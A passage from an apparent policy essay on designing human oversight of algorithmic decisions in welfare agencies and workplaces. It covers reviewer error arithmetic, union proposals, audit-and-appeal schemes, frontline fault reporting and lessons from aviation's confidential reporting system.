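- rotate outside auditors, who might otherwise go easy on a client to keep its business
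- let groups make decisions
- limit each oversight body's power and have others check it
- let affected people appeal and sue
- publish how oversight works and how well it performs

Laux's principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who moves on every few years is harder to capture but knows less about each system. Laux expects the principles to deal more reliably with bad incentives than with a lack of skill.

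Group decisions show why the details matter. Suppose the benefits system makes 300 errors in 10,000 claims, and each officer catches half of the errors and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the correct decisions. If the officers' mistakes are independent, the results are as follows.

| Who reviews each claim | Errors left |
|---|---|
| One officer | 247 |
| Two officers, either of whom can override | 268 |
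| Two officers, who must both agree to override | 226 |
| Three officers, who decide by majority | 153 |

Adding a second officer makes things worse if either can override alone, because false overrides nearly double. Three officers do much better but cost three times as much. If they all see the same score, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

The experiments on discrimination give some reason to distrust reviewers, who passed on a system's bias and added their own preferences. But officers whose work is checked may feel watched and stop admitting doubt. An agency can reduce that risk by using samples of their work to judge how well its oversight works rather than to rank individuals, though it would then learn less about which officers need help.

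### Workers in command

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2023) wants the law to define a "human-in-command" principle, protect human decision-makers and give workers a right to check and revise algorithmic decisions. The TUC, Britain's union federation, wants employers to be legally required to consult unions before using high-risk AI. In the United States, the Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Worker Power and the Voice in the AI Response Report* (2024) recommends joint decision-making, sector-wide oversight and access to a human before a dismissal becomes final.

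The best argument for these proposals is that they would give both employers and workers more information about AI systems. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) warns that AI at work widens the information gap between employers and workers, and leaves managers less able to understand decisions made in their name. According to an article in Social Europe, many shop stewards don't know which systems their company uses, and managers often don't know the details either. An employer that has to negotiate over a system must first find out what it has bought. Workers can also share what they know. The airport's cleaners could have done so if anyone had asked them where the robots would work.

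Collins and Atkinson (2023) argue in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain* that unions can use collective bargaining to influence how employers use algorithmic management systems, so unions don't have to wait for a new statute. The OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining* describes a database of agreements from around the world, some of which provide for human oversight and a right to contest AI decisions.

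Most of these proposals concern AI that employers use on their own workers. They fit less well when the AI is used to make decisions about other people. A caseworkers' union represents caseworkers rather than claimants, and its members may want to keep a review step that protects their jobs even if it adds errors for claimants. American bail judges already had discretion over their decisions, and most of them used it badly.

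The case for giving staff power over their working conditions is stronger than the case for making their every override final. Staff should have a say in caseloads, access to records and whether a tool suits the work. Claimants also need to be represented when these matters are negotiated.

### Audit and appeal instead of review

Perhaps an agency should stop checking individual cases when checking makes decisions worse. No one obviously advocates this, but Green comes close. He would let a system decide when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could lower the quality of its decisions. His warning is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people tend to worsen the performance of an AI that outperforms them.

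In the earlier example of a system that makes 50 errors in 10,000 claims, reviewing every claim raised the total to about 125 errors. At ten minutes a claim, that review would also take almost 1,700 hours. The agency could instead spend 600 of those hours thoroughly auditing 600 randomly chosen claims, and the other 1,100 on claimants whose circumstances are complicated.

But an audit finds patterns and doesn't repair most individual mistakes. If only one wronged claimant in ten appeals, 45 of the 50 errors remain. Michigan's MiDAS also shows the risk of removing people from a system that is often wrong and relying on claimants to object.

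Automation with audit and appeal is therefore defensible only under conditions that Michigan did not meet. Before relying on this approach, an agency should measure the error rate on a random sample, both overall and for different groups. It should keep paying people while they challenge a decision. When an audit finds a fault, staff should search for everyone it affected, including people who never complained. Adjusting child benefit when a child turns six could meet these conditions, but stopping someone's income on suspicion of fraud probably could not, because the evidence is disputed and the harm is hard to reverse.

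### Where the proposals part

The proposals rest on different views about whether anyone can measure the quality of oversight. Green needs to measure it to decide whether an agency may use a system, and so does anyone who wants to drop individual review. Laux also wants tests. In the podcast, he imagined an overseer who receives two sheets of paper saying that bias is bad. That would satisfy a checklist, but only a test would show whether the instructions worked. He accepts that testing is slow and costly. The international standards body ISO was still far from finishing a standard on human oversight.

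Even a precise standard can leave room for argument. Laux describes a recruitment system whose developer considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of men's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails the standard. But the employer cannot invite a fraction of a person, and many people would consider four men and three women fair. An overseer has to decide what to do, and she cannot test by experiment whether her decision was right.

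If nobody can measure how well oversight works, whether an agency may use an AI system depends on where the law places the burden of proof. Green's proposal would bar the agency from using the system, while the AI Act allows its use with a suitable overseer. Green's stricter rule makes more sense where a mistake is hard to reverse.

They also disagree about who should bear the cost of error. The agency bears most of it under a gate, while the claimant bears it under automation followed by appeal. An agency shouldn't settle this alone, because it has a financial interest in the answer. Legislators can settle it fairly simply by deciding whether payments continue while a case is pending.

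The hardest disagreement is about whether human judgement has value apart from accuracy. Crootof and colleagues think dignity and the need to justify a criminal sentence might be reasons to keep a human judge even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. France bans automated decisions in its courts. But a claimant who can't pay the rent may care more about getting the right decision than about whether a person made it.

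An agency can partly avoid the choice by separating the hearing from the decision. An officer can listen to the claimant, explain the score and add missing facts, even if the system then does the calculation. This won't satisfy people who believe that only another person may judge them. People hold that belief most strongly about punishment and accusations of fraud, and much less strongly about working out a child's age.

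These disagreements suggest a division of labour. The law should settle matters in which the employer has an interest: which uses are forbidden, what evidence an agency needs before using a system, who pays for mistakes, and who independently checks a sample. It should also require a stated role for each overseer and enough time to perform it. Staff should decide what lawmakers can't know in advance, such as whether a claimant's explanation is believable, which document would settle the matter, and whether a case is too unusual for the system's categories.

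### From an odd flag to a better rule

Some of what staff learn should change the rules themselves. Wilson and colleagues point out that a control loop in engineering sends information from sensors to a controller, and instructions from the controller back to the machine. Systems that make decisions about people usually lack this feedback, which frontline reports could provide.

Suppose an officer notices that the fraud model keeps flagging people who have just moved house. Her report could travel as follows:

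1. She records the output, what she found and the fact that the system lacked.
2. The agency's analysts check a sample. They find that 60 per cent of flags on recent movers are wrong, compared with 30 per cent of other flags, and stop using the model for movers.
3. The provider asks whether other customers have the same problem, then corrects the model or tells them not to rely on a recent change of address.
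4. The regulator compares reports about several providers and changes its guidance if the fault is common.
5. If the law itself causes the problem, the regulator asks legislators to amend it.

The officer should then hear what happened, or she may not bother next time.

Reports can get lost at every stage. If staff report half of the real faults they notice, the agency and the provider each pass on half of the reports they receive, and the regulator acts on half of those that reach it, one fault in 16 leads to action. The agency may not want to admit that it stopped payments wrongly, and the provider may prefer to blame the user. The AI Act requires deployers and providers to report serious incidents, but a run of wrongly delayed payments might not count as one.

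Legislators could require a channel for reporting smaller faults, a deadline for each reply, and a copy to the regulator when a report goes unanswered. Crootof and colleagues suggest designing the technology itself to treat different reports differently. Because an individual report may be wrong, a medical system might respond differently to a doctor who notes a single error than to the head of a practice who has found a pattern.

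### What aviation can teach

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what an approach clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

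The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report a mistake or hazard in confidence. The reports go to NASA, the space agency, which, unlike the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has no power to punish the people who file them. NASA's analysts remove names, warn the authorities about urgent hazards and publish lessons. The FAA normally waives penalties for an unintentional breach if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

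AI oversight could borrow the practices of sending reports to an independent body, protecting people who report their own mistakes and sharing lessons between employers. A benefits officer might then admit that she had approved 50 flags without reading them because she had no time. Her agency would rarely learn this if her report went to her manager.

The comparison fails in two ways. A pilot mainly needs protection from the regulator, which can take away her licence, while a benefits officer is more likely to fear her employer, and a promise from the regulator wouldn't save her job. Removing the officer's name also might not hide her identity if only three people in her office handle that kind of claim.

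Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, and a near miss frightens everyone who notices it, but an officer who wrongly stops a payment may never find out. Aircraft of one type behave similarly wherever they fly. Two agencies may train the same AI product on different data, and the provider may later change it. A report would therefore have to record the version and settings to be of much use to anyone else.

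Voluntary reports do not show how common a fault is, in aviation or any other field, because people choose what to report. An AI reporting body would also need random samples from agencies. It should accept reports from welfare advisers and claimants too, because they see mistakes that officers never hear about.
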